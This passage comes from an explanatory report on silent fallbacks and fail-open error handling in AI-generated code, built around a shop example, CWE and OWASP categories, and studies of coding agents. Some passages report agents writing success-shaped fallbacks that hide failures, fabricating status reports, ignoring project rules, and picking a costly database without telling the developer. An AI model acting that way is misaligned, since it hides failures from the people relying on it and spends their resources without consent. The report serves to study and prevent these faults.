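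### Running the agent again

Another possible check is to give the agent the same task several times and compare the results. This works if its mistakes are random, but Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, found that they often aren't. Four models each tried to fix 50 bugs from real Python projects, with five attempts per bug. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 of its runs, but only 44% of the fixes passed the projects' tests. For 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its fixes failed.

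On most tasks, each of the four models either passed all five runs or failed all five. If each run had an independent 44% chance of success, GPT-5 would have failed all five runs on only about three tasks. On eight tasks, every model failed every run. Mehta attributes many of these failures to descriptions whose obvious reading points away from the real fault.

Mehta also describes the repeated wrong fixes as nearly identical, which overstates the evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of GPT-5's wrong fixes for the same task overlapped by 0.27, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated tasks. However, fixes for the same bug will have more in common than fixes for different bugs. All of GPT-5's repeated fixes, including the correct ones, scored 0.29 on what appears to be the same measure. There is good evidence that the failures were repeated, but little sign that the wrong fixes were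 unusually alike.

Five runs could easily produce five versions of *get_price* that read the wrong field, since each run starts from the same incomplete description. A team that took their agreement as confirmation would be more confident in the mistake. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%, and asking it to write a failing test first resulted in a rate of 44.0%.

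The models in this experiment are no longer the strongest, and the projects' own tests did catch these fixes. The shop doesn't have that protection if the agent wrote all of its tests.

### Monitoring that counts crashes

After approval, the function goes live. Suppose the supplier's service then fails for an hour, during which the shop makes 2,000 price requests. The short version raises an exception for each one. If the checkout doesn't handle them, customers see error pages, and the high failure rate sets off an alarm within minutes.

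The longer version returns 2,000 prices of 0. The web server records each page as delivered successfully, so the error rate doesn't change and the shop's measured availability is 100%. Pages may load more slowly while the function waits for the supplier, or faster if the supplier refuses connections immediately. Even if the handler logs a warning, it won't trigger an alarm that counts only exceptions and failed requests. Monitoring also misses a permission check that lets a request through after an error, because the server records an ordinary successful visit.

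The average order value would fall during the outage, but a shop that tracks this figure probably uses it to follow sales, and a manager could mistake the drop for the effect of a promotion. The number of orders might even rise.

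## When a failed check lets the request through

Some functions decide whether a request may go ahead, for example by checking a password. If such a function catches every error and returns a default, that default determines whether the request goes ahead after an error. Code fails open if it allows an action when an error stops the check from completing, and it fails closed if it refuses. A price of 0 costs the shop money on each order, but a login check that fails open can let a stranger change every price in the catalogue.

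### Refusing by default

The usual advice is to refuse access unless the system finds a reason to grant it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder that MITRE's *CWE-636* cites, recommends this under the name "fail-safe defaults". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a programmer's mistake in code that looks for permission tends to lock out someone who should get in, and people soon discover the fault. If the code instead looks for reasons to exclude people, a mistake tends to let the wrong person in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

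Suppose the shop has a page for editing prices. It could admit only people on a staff list, or anyone who isn't on a list of banned users. If the list fails to load and the program uses an empty one instead, the staff rule admits nobody and the ban rule admits everybody.

### How security bodies classify it

MITRE uses the name "Not Failing Securely", or alternatively "Failing Open", for a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options, such as the weakest encryption or the most permissive access rules. According to MITRE, this weakness typically comes from wanting a system to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. Shop owners who want no error pages have much the same motive. But MITRE describes a design decision, whereas an agent may add a catch-all handler without anyone having decided what should happen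 after an error.

Neighbouring entries describe the code more than its effect. CWE-396 covers catching a generic exception, and CWE-390 covers detecting an error and taking no action. The longer *get_price* fits CWE-396 but not CWE-636, because a price of 0 gives nobody extra access.

The same weaknesses now appear in the OWASP Top 10, the best-known list of web application risks, published by a non-profit security organisation. The 2025 edition has a new category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which SecurityWeek reported in tenth place. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) explains that an application can mishandle an unusual situation by not preventing it, not noticing it or responding badly to it.

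The category's rank doesn't measure how common fail-open code is. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, based on the release candidate from November 2025, lists 24 weaknesses in the category. They include failing open and catching generic exceptions, but also uncaught exceptions, division by zero and error messages that reveal sensitive information. OWASP also counted applications with at least one instance of a weakness, so an application with one bad handler counts the same as one with hundreds.

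### A login check that returns a default user

When someone logs in to the shop, the server gives their browser a token, a short text containing a user ID and an expiry time. The token's digital signature shows that the shop's login system issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The browser sends the token with every request. To check the signature, the shop needs a public key, which it fetches from a key server.

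```python
DEFAULT_USER = User("demo", role="staff")

def current_user(token):
    try:
        key = key_server.fetch_key()
        claims = verify(token, key)
        return users.find(claims["user_id"])
    except Exception:
        return DEFAULT_USER
```

The demo account is placeholder data from development, when the programmer wanted to open the staff pages without logging in. An ordinary test passes because the function returns the right person when the token is valid and the key server is working.

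Suppose a customer logged in yesterday and the token expired overnight. The next morning, *verify* raises an exception and the handler returns the demo account, which lets the customer edit prices. Without doing anything wrong, the customer has gained rights that a fresh login would not have given.

A malformed token has the same result. If an attacker sends the text "abc", *verify* can't read it and raises an exception, and the site then treats the attacker as a member of staff. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or forge a signature. Anyone who experiments with the site for a few minutes could find this.

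If the key server is unreachable, *fetch_key* raises an exception before the function checks the token. Every visitor then becomes the demo user, including customers and staff with valid tokens. The shop's records attribute all staff changes to "demo", which makes it hard to separate an employee's edits from an intruder's. An attacker who can overload the key server can cause this deliberately.

The fail-closed version separates an invalid token from a failure to check one:

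```python
def current_user(token):
    try:
        key = key_server.fetch_key()
    except KeyServerUnavailable:
        raise TemporarilyUnavailable()
    try:
        claims = verify(token, key)
    except InvalidToken:
        raise LoginRequired()
    return users.find(claims["user_id"])
```

Expired and malformed tokens both count as *InvalidToken* here. The web server turns *LoginRequired* into a login page and *TemporarilyUnavailable* into a message asking the visitor to try again later. Any other exception propagates and stops the request.

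| Situation | Version with a default user | Fail-closed version |
|---|---|---|
| Valid token, key server working | The person's own account | The person's own account |
| Expired token | Staff access | Login page |
| Malformed token | Staff access | Login page |
| Key server unreachable | Staff access for everyone | Temporary refusal for everyone |

### What failing closed costs

The last row shows the drawback of the safer version. If the key server works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During that time, the fail-closed shop refuses everyone who needs to log in, including customers ready to pay. A manager who looks only at availability might prefer the first version because it never turns anyone away.

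If the key server is down, the shop can use a saved copy of the public key for up to a day. This recovers much of the lost availability without failing open. The function still verifies each token's signature and expiry time, so it rejects expired and malformed tokens. The risk is narrower than with failing open, but if a thief steals the private key that signs tokens and the login system withdraws the matching public key, the shop could accept forged tokens for up to a day longer. As with the hour-old price, someone has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

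The shop can also keep serving pages that don't need a login, such as the catalogue, if a function returns an anonymous user with no rights after an error. The price-editing page still fails closed because it requires a staff role. But the same anonymous user would pass a check that only refuses banned customers, so each restricted page has to require permission.

### Rate limits, fraud checks and audit logs

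Other protective code can fail in the same way. The shop might ask an outside service how risky an order is, on a scale where 0 means no sign of fraud:

```python
def fraud_score(order):
    try:
        return fraud_service.score(order)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

This function is almost the same as the longer *get_price*, but here 0 means the order is approved. During an outage, the shop ships every order, including those placed with stolen cards. Refusing every order would also be expensive, since most customers are honest. A shop can avoid both problems by accepting each order and holding it until the service recovers or a person reviews it.

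A rate limit caps how many requests one visitor can make in a given time. If the database that counts the requests fails and the code assumes a count of 0, the limit disappears. On an online shop's login page, this lets an attacker guess passwords as fast as the server can answer. On the product search page, letting requests through (failing open) may be the better choice, because the limit protects the shop from heavy traffic and refusing every search would also be an outage.

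An audit log records who did what, for instance which employee changed a price. It doesn't grant permission, but a shop may require a record of every price change. If the code swallows an error from the log and makes the change anyway, that requirement has failed open, and an investigator later finds no trace of the change. The shop can prevent this by saving the price and the audit record in a single database transaction, which saves both or neither. The drawback is that nobody can change a price while the log is broken.

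Parris reports that coding agents consistently put silent exception handlers into audit-critical code, across hundreds of generated functions in the systems that prompted the idea for AIRA. This is one developer's observation, and the comparison of AI-attributed and human-written files gives no separate figures for audit records or for ways around safeguards.

### Fail-open flaws in published software

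GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* links 129 published vulnerabilities to CWE-636. A September 2026 record describes a flaw in Craft CMS, a program for running websites. When Craft CMS failed to connect to its database, it treated the failure as a sign that it had not yet been installed and opened parts of its installer to anonymous visitors on a live site. An attacker with a session from before the outage could use the installer to read secrets such as database passwords. The flaw gave attackers no way to cause an outage, so they had to wait for one.

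An earlier case involved a missing encryption extension instead of an outage. On servers without this standard extension, the WordPress plugin Frontend Admin mishandled the resulting error and let strangers create administrator accounts. The record lists the flaw as critical.

OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, installed plugins even when its security scan had failed. Its maintainers rated this as low severity, partly because the user could see that the scan had failed and partly because the user would first have to choose an untrusted plugin. A user who sees the failure has a chance to stop, but the shop's owners get no such warning from the demo account.

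The 129 records are a loose count of fail-open flaws. They include an attack that could crash HashiCorp's Vault, a system for storing secrets, by exhausting its memory, which is hard to describe as letting a request through. The records for Craft, Frontend Admin and OpenClaw don't show whether people or models wrote the faulty code.

### Security flaws in agents' repairs

No published study appears to measure whether AI-written code fails open more often than human-written code, though several are worded in ways that could lead readers to think they do.

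In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) use "silent failure" for a repair that passes the available checks but leaves or creates a security flaw, rather than for a program that hides its own errors. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid traces, each recording one framework's attempt at one task. Automated screening flagged 252 repairs, and manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures, about 17% of all traces.

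| What the agent did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Left out a protection the task needed | 82 |
| Added an incomplete protection | 36 |
| Introduced a new vulnerability | 41 |
| Wrote a password or other secret into the code | 10 |
| Put a vulnerability into test code | 1 |

The last three rows make up the 52 cases, or 5% of the traces, in which the repair created a new flaw. Bai and colleagues sorted all 170 failures under ten detailed codes, none of them for error handling, so the number of fail-open handlers among the 52 is unknown and could be zero. Of the 52 cases, 32 were in configuration and seven were in authentication code, where a faulty login check would be most likely to appear. The new flaws included pages that disclosed information and links that could redirect users to another site.

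The screening would probably have missed the shop's login function anyway. It relied on high-severity warnings from Bandit, a security scanner for Python, and on a score that rises when user input reaches a dangerous operation such as a system command. A handler that returns a staff account contains no such operation. So the fact that the results include no fail-open cases is weak evidence that agents don't write them.

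Incomplete protections scored higher for exploitability than missing ones, averaging 17.7 against 10.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. Bai and colleagues suggest that a visible defence can persuade reviewers that the problem is solved. A login check that fails open could mislead them in the same way, since it looks like a guard but rejects nothing. However, the score comes from patterns in the code, not from actual attacks.

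### The category of inadequate error handling

A study from Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, has a category that sounds closer to this problem, "Inadequate I/O error-handling". In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) had five models write solutions to 4,442 Java tasks and searched them with Sonar's own analyser. The category accounted for between 4.9% and 7.8% of each model's vulnerabilities, which works out to about 35 of the 559 found across all five models.

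Sabra and colleagues describe the category as failing to catch, propagate or properly handle critical exceptions from untrusted sources, but the category is based on a single rule, S1989, which flags exceptions that escape from a servlet, a Java component that answers web requests. An escaped exception can crash the component or show a visitor internal details. The rule could flag a login check that lets an exception escape, yet accept one that catches the exception and returns a staff account. The 35 cases are real weaknesses, but their number doesn't measure how often code fails open.

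The analyser classifies swallowed and otherwise mishandled exceptions as bugs instead, and they made up 12% to 17% of each model's total. Those figures don't separate a handler in a login check from one in a date formatter. Only one of the 559 vulnerabilities involved a login token whose signature the code never verified. The study has no human-written code for comparison, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.

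### Security comparisons by authorship

Studies that compare AI-written and human-written code mostly count flaws other than failed checks that let requests through. *SWE-chat* (2026), which follows real users' sessions with coding agents, used a scanner and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in commits written by agents, compared with 0.12 in commits written by people alone. The reported types are mainly ways to inject commands or file paths into a program.

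In C, Improta and colleagues found more security issues in the human-written functions than in those from any of three models. But the models' functions contained more race conditions, in which something changes after a program checks it and before the program uses it. Each model's code had between 3,739 and 6,593 cases, compared with 3,089 in the human code. In a race condition, the check succeeds and then goes out of date, so it isn't failing open either.

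Bad exception handling makes up a small share of the security problems reported by scanners that can recognise it. In one group of AI-written patches, *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) counted 39 cases where input could run as code and two of improper exception handling. This is consistent with Parris's results on suppressed exceptions, because AIRA isn't designed to detect security vulnerabilities.

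It is also hard to tell which code a model wrote. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) sorted published vulnerabilities by whether a person or a model had introduced them, using a detector that was right about 72% of the time. More than a quarter of the labels are therefore likely to be wrong, so a modest difference in how often people and models introduce a rare flaw would be hard to see. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) instead selects applications by the marks that Claude Code and Lovable, a tool for building web applications, leave in a project's history. Its collection of vulnerabilities would be a better source of fail-open cases.

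To measure the difference more directly, researchers could ask programmers and models to write the same login check. They could then send each version an expired token and a malformed one, switch off the key server, and count how many versions let the request through.

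## What late discovery costs in debugging and damaged data

When the short version of *get_price* fails, the shop loses sales until a programmer fixes the fault. When the longer version fails, sales continue, but each one may record a wrong price. The damage therefore grows with the detection delay, the time between a failure and someone noticing it. A crash is often noticed within minutes, but a hidden error can go unnoticed for weeks, after which the shop has to find the fault and correct every record it affected.

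### Finding the fault

Suppose the shop's accountant notices at the end of the month that revenue is too low for the amount of stock sold. A programmer has to work backwards from the revenue report, which adds up orders, to the checkout, which calculated the order totals, and then to *get_price*, which supplied the prices. Along the way, the programmer could suspect theft, a promotion or a spreadsheet error. The original exception would have shown the line and the reason, but the handler discarded it weeks ago. If the supplier's service is working when the programmer tests *get_price*, the function returns the right price and seems fine.

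Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, studied 109 failures in which software broke its guarantees without signalling an error. The failures came from nine systems, such as databases and file stores, that each run across many machines. In one failure, ZooKeeper, a service that programs use to find one another, kept listing a program that had crashed. The symptom appeared in other programs, which kept trying to connect to the crashed one. Users described how they had noticed the problem in 34 cases, always through an indirect clue. In about a third of these cases, the clue was an error in another request, and in the rest it was something odd in the logs, the files or the speed of other tasks. Most of the 109 failures came from faulty logic, not swallowed exceptions, but whoever investigates a swallowed exception also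 starts from an indirect clue.

Two Google outages show how differently a crash and a false zero can unfold. In June 2025, blank fields in a policy update crashed a program that checks requests to Google Cloud, and the crash spread to every region. Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the crash to missing error handling, so an unhandled error can do serious damage. But according to Cyber Security News, Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and deployed a kill switch within 40.

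In October 2020, part of an old quota system began to report falsely that Google's user ID service was using no resources. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* explains that a grace period delayed the effect until December, when an automated system cut the service's quota, and Gmail, YouTube and other services failed for 47 minutes. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they didn't cover a reported load of zero. Google noticed the outage at once, but it could have prevented it by correcting the false figure at any time in the previous two months or so.

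### 200 wrong orders or 6,000

Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day, and in 2% of them a price request fails because the supplier's service times out. The longer *get_price* then produces 200 wrong orders a day. After a detection delay of *D* days, the total is

10,000 × 0.02 × *D* = 200*D*

If each wrong order contains one item that should have cost 12.50, the shop loses these amounts:

| Detection delay | Wrong orders | Money not charged |
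|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 2,500 |
| 7 days | 1,400 | 17,500 |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 75,000 |

The code change is the same in every row, since the programmer deletes the handler or writes a better one, but correcting the data takes more work the longer the fault goes unnoticed. If finding the fault takes *F* hours and correcting one order takes *r* hours, the total work after *D* days is *F* + 200*rD* hours. With eight hours to find the fault and five minutes per order, the shop needs about 25 hours of work after one day and 508 hours after 30. Finding the fault may also take longer after a month, because logs expire and people forget what they changed, but that time doesn't grow with every order.

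If the supplier can provide its past prices, a script could correct all 6,000 records at once, so the number of records would affect the work much less. The shop would still have to decide whether to ask 6,000 customers for more money, and most would probably accept the loss.

The default value also affects how easily the shop can find the wrong orders. If the shop sends free samples with another 100 orders a day, a search for prices of 0 after 30 days finds 9,000 orders, of which 3,000 are correct. If the handler had returned a plausible 9.99 instead, that search would find none of the wrong orders, and someone would have to compare all 300,000 orders with the supplier's past prices.

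Regular checks limit how long a fault goes unnoticed. If the accountant checks the orders every 30 days and always spots any fault, one that begins on a random day lasts 15 days on average and produces 3,000 wrong orders. A weekly check reduces the average to 700 wrong orders.

### Copies of a wrong value

The shop copies the wrong total from the order table to an invoice, adds it to a tax return and uses the sales figures to decide what to stock. A product priced at 0 may sell unusually well, so the shop could order more of it. Correcting the original order doesn't correct these copies, some of which have already left the company. If the shop keeps backups for 14 days and finds the fault after 30 days, every backup contains wrong orders too.

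Delay can also remove the chance to recover. Lou and colleagues describe a failure in which Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, lost some messages after confirming to the sender that it had stored them. If Kafka had returned an error instead, the sender could have tried again.

A language model can turn an error message into convincing text. Wu's personal-assistant system searches a collection of notes for common themes. A malformed character once caused a request to fail, and a logging function wrote "HTTP Error 400" where the next step expected notes. The model that received these messages wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to Wu as a routine digest. The analysis looked like news, which hid a fault that a reader would have recognised from the original message.

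### How long failures stay hidden

Wu's postmortem study, published in June 2026, covers eight weeks of that system's operation. The 22 incidents it examines went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorts them into five classes by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Typical silence |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour of the operating system or another platform | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks |
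| Code built on a wrong assumption about its surroundings | 4 | Days |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | Hours to days |
| Errors turned into invented content | 4 | Hours to days |
| Missed operating steps and misleading diagnostic tools | 8 | Up to 60 days |

Another class of failure lasted longer than swallowed errors. In the 60-day case, a backup to an external disk failed because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to it. The diagnostic tools had no access either, so they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks before finding the right one.

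Wu found that noticing a silent failure generally took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. The backup case is a partial exception because much of that time went to diagnosis.

Gorelik (2026), in *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero*, describes a simple failure that was discovered after a short delay. Gorelik's product, Loud Camel, helps academics promote their research and uses a language model to score items for relevance. One Sunday in May, the model's answer was cut off at its length limit. A parser, the code that turns the answer into structured data, repaired the fragment into an object with the wrong field names. The next step recognised none of them and gave every item a score of 0. The user received an empty report, which looked like a week with no good matches.

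Two other parts of the program failed in the same way over the next three days. Gorelik believes one line of warning would have turned "a four-day silent outage into a four-minute fix". Nobody timed the four minutes, though, and someone would still have had to repair the parser. Gorelik doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Developers sometimes first learn of a failure from a bill. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects 547 safety failures that users of AI coding tools reported on GitHub. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset. Without warning the developer, the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400, for a setup that should have cost about $30. At that rate, noticing after one month would have limited the bill to about $400.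 No exception was involved, but the cost grew with the delay, as the shop's losses did.

Of the 547 incidents, 170 involved data loss. Some of those were obvious deletions, and people who file bug reports are not typical users, so the share is weak evidence of how often agents damage data unnoticed.

Agents don't reliably find failures sooner by writing checks into their programs. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), those checks missed at least half of the failures in four of five domains, including two Atari games and a system that adjusts a service's capacity. In the fifth, the game Craftax, the checks written by Codex caught all eight failures. These counts can be misleading because a few faulty changes can cause many failures. In one of the Atari games, five changes accounted for 187 of the 295 failures.

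### Who notices

A person reading the system's output found about 70% of Wu's silent failures. Wu noticed, for instance, that a digest seemed shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated rule checks kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, without writing any code.

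The tests' record is poor partly because the study includes only failures that reached the live system while every automated indicator looked healthy. Wu acknowledges that this leaves out anything the tests caught. The 70% figure is more informative, although an unusually attentive owner may have pushed it up.

Wu also reviewed whether the rule checks in place beforehand could have caught the first 15 incidents. The checks could not have fully caught any of them, but could have given a partial warning in two cases. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of that kind of fault. Wu then added new guards and judged that they would block the same kind of failure, at least in large part, in 13 of the 15 cases. That figure is an assessment by the people and the AI model that built the guards, not a count of repeat failures the guards stopped.

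Two days after Wu repaired a missing import (a line that makes another piece of code available) in one place, an automated tool introduced the same mistake in eight others. Wu records no recurrence of any fault after the system began automatically scanning the whole project for it.

These results come from one system with one owner, built around language models that write text for a person to read. A payment system produces less text in which a reader could notice something odd. The study also leaves out failures still unnoticed when it ended, so the longest delays may exceed 60 days.

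Reading output to find errors works less well when only some of it is wrong. If a shop employee looked at 20 random orders a day, they would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) each day of seeing at least one of the 2% with a wrong price. On average, they would take three days to find one, and by then about 600 orders would have a wrong price. This assumes they recognise every wrong price on sight.

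### Badly handled errors before AI

Mishandled errors caused serious failures long before programmers had language models. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo et al., 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems and classed 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of these, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal, but handled it badly and caused the catastrophe. Only 25% of the less serious failures involved bad error handling.

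In about 12 of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it. One occurred in HBase, a database that splits table sections that grow too large. The code removed the old section's record and then failed to create the new sections. The handler logged "split failed" and continued, and the data was lost. The developers fixed the handler by making it retry the split.

Stopping was not always the less harmful choice. In about four cases, a handler that caught too many kinds of exception shut down the whole system. A brief fault in one component of HDFS, a file system, brought down every machine that stored data. The programmer had meant the shutdown only for version incompatibility errors.

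The study is strong evidence that bad handlers cause severe failures, but weaker evidence about failures that stay hidden. Only one of the 48 failures showed up as an incorrect result, as a price of 0 would. Most of the others involved lost data, a crash or a system that stopped responding. The developers had also logged every ignored error except one.

Those logs made diagnosis easier, though not quick. Of the 198 failures, 76% produced an explicit error message. Among the 73 failures the researchers reproduced, the median one printed 824 log messages, so someone still had to find the useful ones. An empty handler removes logged messages, which *Be Conservative*, by Yuan, Park and colleagues, points out are often the only evidence of why a system failed in the field.

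Lou and colleagues' later sample gives a better idea of how common silent failures are. On average, they made up 39% of the failures sampled from the nine systems, and developers gave 45% of the cases studied in depth one of the two highest priorities. In 73% of those cases, the project already tested the guarantee that the software broke, but not under the conditions that triggered the failure.

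### Debugging time in AI-written code

Few published studies measure debugging time for AI-written code, and most of those cover failures that people could see. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), 31.7% of agent-generated projects needed manual debugging, which took an average of 15 minutes each, or about eight hours per 100 projects generated. These projects had visibly failed, so the 15 minutes exclude any time spent discovering that something was wrong or repairing records.

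*Evolving with AI* (2026) tracked two years of developers' activity logs. Debugging events fell among developers who didn't use AI tools but showed no clear trend among those who did. Either group may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, and the count doesn't measure hours spent debugging. A swallowed exception also adds nothing to the count until someone notices its effects.

Developers' own estimates are higher, but they are impressions. Jamie Twiss, who ran the missing-column test, estimated that tasks that used to take about five hours with AI help now often take seven or eight. A user in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection reported losing "multiple hours" to an agent's mistakes. Neither recorded how much of the time went to hidden failures rather than other problems.

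How often merged code needs later repair is another indirect measure, and the results conflict. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) checked whether merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days. About 3.7% of agents' requests did, compared with 2.3% of people's, and within the same projects the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents. Half of the fixes came in the first week. A fault like the 60-day backup failure would fall outside the 30-day window.

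*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) instead traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them, and found such changes in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. The difference was statistically significant in only one quarter of the period. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. This may be partly because the study counted only human fixes, and agents often repair their own work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent had opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' pull requests.

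All three methods depend on somebody fixing the fault, so they count an unnoticed fallback as sound code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) avoids this problem by using analysis tools to search for faults directly. It covers about 302,600 commits by AI tools in public projects. The commits introduced 484,366 issues, and the most common type was overly broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. In one, Claude Code changed how ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, loads its stored data. If the file can't be read, a bare *except: pass* discards the error.

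Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, so an issue that is still there after a few months may well stay. The study didn't include human-written code for comparison and gives no separate survival rate for exception handlers. A handler that stays in the code does no harm while the operation inside it succeeds, but nobody knows how many of the 41,374 handlers have already hidden a failure.

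## Detecting and preventing silent fallbacks

A silent fallback is easiest to prevent before an agent writes it. Once the code exists, a review, an automated check or a test can stop it before release. After release, detection depends on alarms and on people noticing odd results.

### What vendors' instructions forbid

An agent that obeyed OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, with its ban on "success-shaped fallbacks", would not write the longer version of *get_price*.

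OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, its guidance as of December 2026, has no such line. Its suggested coding prompt covers reuse of existing code, readable names and needless abstraction. It also tells the model to skip new tests unless the user requests them, the project requires them, or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests would miss. An agent could therefore leave out a test for supplier outages, so a team that wants one should require it in the project's rules.

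The missing line is weak evidence that newer models have stopped using silent fallbacks, because the older guide contains a complete prompt and the newer one only short additions for behaviours that OpenAI has seen in GPT-6.2. OpenAI may now see fewer silent fallbacks, or it may have left error handling to each project's rules. Neither guide reports how often silent fallbacks occur. Under the newer guide, the model should state its assumptions and keep them reversible, so an agent without a supplier key would at least have to tell the user that it had assumed a price.

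Anthropic's instructions instead target unnecessary error handling. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy captured by someone outside Anthropic on 9 December 2025, includes the line "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends the same wording for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which it describes as prone to overengineering, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* keeps it for that newer model.

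All three then include a rule to validate only at system boundaries, such as user input and external services. The supplier's service is external, so the rule permits a handler in *get_price* but doesn't specify what the handler should do. The rule addresses Karpathy's complaint about needless handlers more than the shop's problem. Another suggested prompt in *Prompting best practices* is more useful here because it includes an instruction to tell the user if a task is infeasible instead of working around it.

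Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) announced a move from giving models rules to relying on their judgement. Anthropic had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Its examples of discarded rules concern comments and planning documents, not error handling. The Product Compass newsletter captured the prompts in *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received the full set of rules, including one against adding error handling. If that capture is right, an agent's instructions on error handling depend on which model the user picks.

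Anthropic doesn't describe the evaluations behind "no measurable loss". If the evaluations only run tests with working services, both versions of *get_price* would get the same score. The shorter prompt also tells the model to write code that reads like the surrounding code. In a project full of handlers that return 0, this could lead the model to write another one.

### Whether agents follow instructions

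*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 pull requests by agents and reported that agents failed to follow constructive logging requests 67% of the time. But only 61 of the pull requests came with any logging instruction, and the 67% matches the 10 out of 15 requests in task descriptions that agents did not follow. Two of those 15 requests asked the agent to remove logging.

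| Where the request appeared | Requests to add or change logging | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | 13 | 5 |
| Project instruction file | 36 | 3 |

In total, agents failed to follow 41 of these 49 requests, or 84%. But a general instruction to log errors may not apply to every change, and some agents may never have received the project's file. The agents also used old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A logging request is a poor substitute for a ban on fallbacks, because an agent can log a warning as requested and still return 0.

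*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader estimate of how often agents follow instructions. The researchers turned instructions from project files into small programs that inspect an agent's commits, and could check 2,053 instructions this way. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. These all-or-nothing results are more likely because the median instruction had only three relevant commits and about a quarter had only one. Average compliance was 49.2% for instructions about testing and 59.8% overall.

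Whether agents follow a rule seems to depend on what type of rule it is. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' policies about AI-written contributions. Agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that AI had written the code, but never followed rules that required them to refuse the task or hand it to a person. Quoting the rule in the prompt raised disclosure to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but three of the four agents still never refused. A rule against inventing a price when the supplier's key is missing also requires an agent to hold back, though reporting an error is a much smaller step than abandoning the task.

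Reorganising the instruction file probably won't help much. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied four features of the file's structure, and *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that 1,650 Claude Code sessions showed no detectable effect on compliance.

### A second pass over the code

Some programmers let the agent finish, then ask it to reread its changes and replace every placeholder return with an error that describes the failure. In `get_price`, the second pass should turn `return 0` into `raise SupplierUnavailable(product_id)`. They reason that a model can miss an instruction while writing code but still catch the fault when checking for nothing else.

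A vague request to reflect may not be enough. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) found that agents complied with 67.0% of project rules when the rules were only in the prompt, and with 50.3% when a language model reflected on the work. The rules covered general matters such as style and build commands, so a request that names the exact pattern to look for could do better.

Anthropic advises using a separate reviewer. According to its guide to Claude Fable 5, verifiers that start with a fresh context tend to outperform self-critique. Its *PR Review Toolkit* includes such a reviewer, the "Silent Failure Hunter", which looks for hidden error-handling problems and inadequate logging. The reviewer's description gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The reviewer would need to see the checkout code.

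The Fable 5 guide also recommends telling the model to check each claim about its progress against a result from the session. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests, but gives no figure. The instruction only covers how the agent reports its work, so it doesn't prevent the agent from writing a function that returns 0 and describing it accurately.

### Static rules and their false alarms

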